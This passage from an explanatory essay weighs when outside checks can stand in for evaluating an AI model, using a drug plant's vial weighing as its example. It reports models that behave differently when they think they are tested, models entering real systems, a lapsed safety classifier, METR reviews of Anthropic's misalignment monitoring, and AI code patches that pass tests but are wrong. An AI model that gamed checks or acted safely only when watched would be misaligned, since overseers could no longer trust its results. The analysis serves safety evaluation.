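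A model can also mistake real use for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but it entered real systems. A model that was careful only when it thought a situation was real would be dangerous whenever it made this mistake.

Evaluators can avoid recognisable tests by verifying random samples of the model's ordinary work, as with the vials. This works for frequent errors that people can detect afterwards. It does not work for rare catastrophic actions, because it is too dangerous to wait for one in real use, so evaluators have to rely on artificial tests for those risks.

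### Safeguards that lapse and references that expire

The seventh condition is hard to meet because a vendor may change a model without telling customers. Two more problems came up in 2026.

A check can stop working without anyone noticing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens what goes into or comes out of a model. The gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, affected protection against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Sending the classifier a harmless test input every day that it should block would serve the same purpose as the plant's sealed vial.

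Reference material can also leak into the training data of later models. Before Epoch AI finished writing up its experiment, new models came out whose training data probably included the human researchers' paper. GPT-6 Astra then got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published method, without citing the source. Epoch AI could no longer use the task to test whether such models can invent something new. The plant's sealed vial avoids this problem as long as no later network is trained on pictures of it.

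### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In its Risk Report, Anthropic argues, among other things, that the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment* was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests partly on surrounding checks, but also on what the models can do in secret, how Anthropic trained them and how they behaved in tests. For the worst case, in which a severe, undiscovered misalignment affects everything the model does, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

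In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact anything.

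An argument from limited capabilities is a claim about the model itself, so it does not support replacing evaluation of the model with checks. It also gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. It is also getting harder to test how close a model is to such a threshold. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between the newest models.

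Outsiders can check such judgements only in part. METR's evaluators saw extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish their main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That reason is understandable, but the redactions prevent readers from recalculating the result, which they could do for a proficiency test whose assigned value and data were published.

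A plant manager might fairly object that all this concerns catastrophes, which nobody needs to rule out to copy a number from a certificate. Whether the objection holds depends on what the model is allowed to do.

### Three uses of one model

The table compares the plant's three uses of the language model with the conditions. It assumes that in the first two uses, the model can only return a figure or propose a change.

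| Condition | Copying a density from a certificate | Code change accepted if tests pass | Open-ended advice on a doubtful batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use and tolerable error | Right product, digits and unit | Clear only where the requirements are | Not stated |
| 2. Check before effect | Yes, a program blocks mismatches | Yes, if nothing runs before the tests | Only if staff verify before acting |
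| 3. Known detection rate | Close to 100% for wrong digits, measurable for wrong rows | Rarely known | Unknown |
| 4. Separate failures | Yes, the comparison uses no AI | Doubtful, especially if the model wrote the tests | Doubtful, staff may rely on the model's reasons |
| 5. Reference values | The certificate | Only for the cases tested | Usually none in time |
| 6. Outside tests | Easy, on routine certificates | Possible, with tests the model has not seen | Slow and expensive |
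| 7. Changes noticed | Needed mainly for new certificate layouts | New measurements for each version | Hard to notice |
| Low-risk without evaluating the model? | Yes, if the row check works | Not on these tests alone | No |

Copying a figure comes closest to a certifying algorithm, which lets users accept an answer without trusting the program that found it. The model returns the density and its position in the document. An ordinary program compares the characters at that position with the copied figure and blocks the entry if they differ. The plant still needs the model to find the density, which is hard because suppliers use many layouts.

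The comparison would miss a figure copied correctly from the wrong row. Suppose the certificate lists two strengths of the drug, with densities of 1.000 and 1.020 g/mL. If the model copies the second figure for the weaker product, the laboratory will calculate 9.80 mL for a vial that holds 10.00 mL, an error that uses up the whole tolerance. The program therefore also has to confirm the product name and the unit. Engineers can measure how well it does this by testing it on certificates with deliberately confusing rows.

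With that addition, most of the problems in this section no longer matter. Even a model that detected the test, or that had learned to pass checks by any means, could pass this one only by returning the right figure from the right row, so staff at the plant don't need to know why it got the figure right. The draft Annex 22 would still bar a language model from this task if the task counted as critical, which seems stricter than the risk requires.

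Code is harder because tests cover only some of the situations a program will meet. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu studied this problem using SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. SWE-bench counts a *patch*, a proposed change to the code, as correct if it passes selected tests. The researchers found that 7.8% of the patches counted as correct even though they failed the developers' full set of tests, and that 29.6% of the patches that passed behaved differently from the developers' own solution. On inspection, 28.6% of these differing patches were certainly wrong, or roughly 8% of all patches that passed. A plant that accepted 50 such changes a year would install about four wrong ones.

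Human maintainers are stricter still. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Some of their reasons concerned code quality rather than whether the code worked, so half overstates the share of changes that behave wrongly. Both studies also used older agents than today's, and better ones probably write fewer wrong patches, but a better agent does not make the tests more thorough. The tests can also be faulty. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks in a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, are broken.

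The plant can do more than accept any change to its balance program that passes its tests. It can run the old and new versions on 10,000 saved weighings and have an engineer explain every difference. It can also hide some tests from the model and insert faults deliberately to see how many the whole process catches. If the change affects only how a report looks, these checks may be enough. If it affects which vials the balance ejects, the model is altering the check that made the vial network acceptable, and the plant should verify the program at least as thoroughly as one written by a person.

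A model's advice fails almost every condition when someone acts on it directly. For example, the model might recommend releasing a batch because the low readings probably came from foam. That explanation is plausible but may be wrong for this batch. The supervisor can check it by weighing the vials and base the release decision on the weights. The advice then only suggests what to look at first, and a wrong suggestion wastes an hour, as long as the supervisor weighs the vials even when the explanation sounds convincing.
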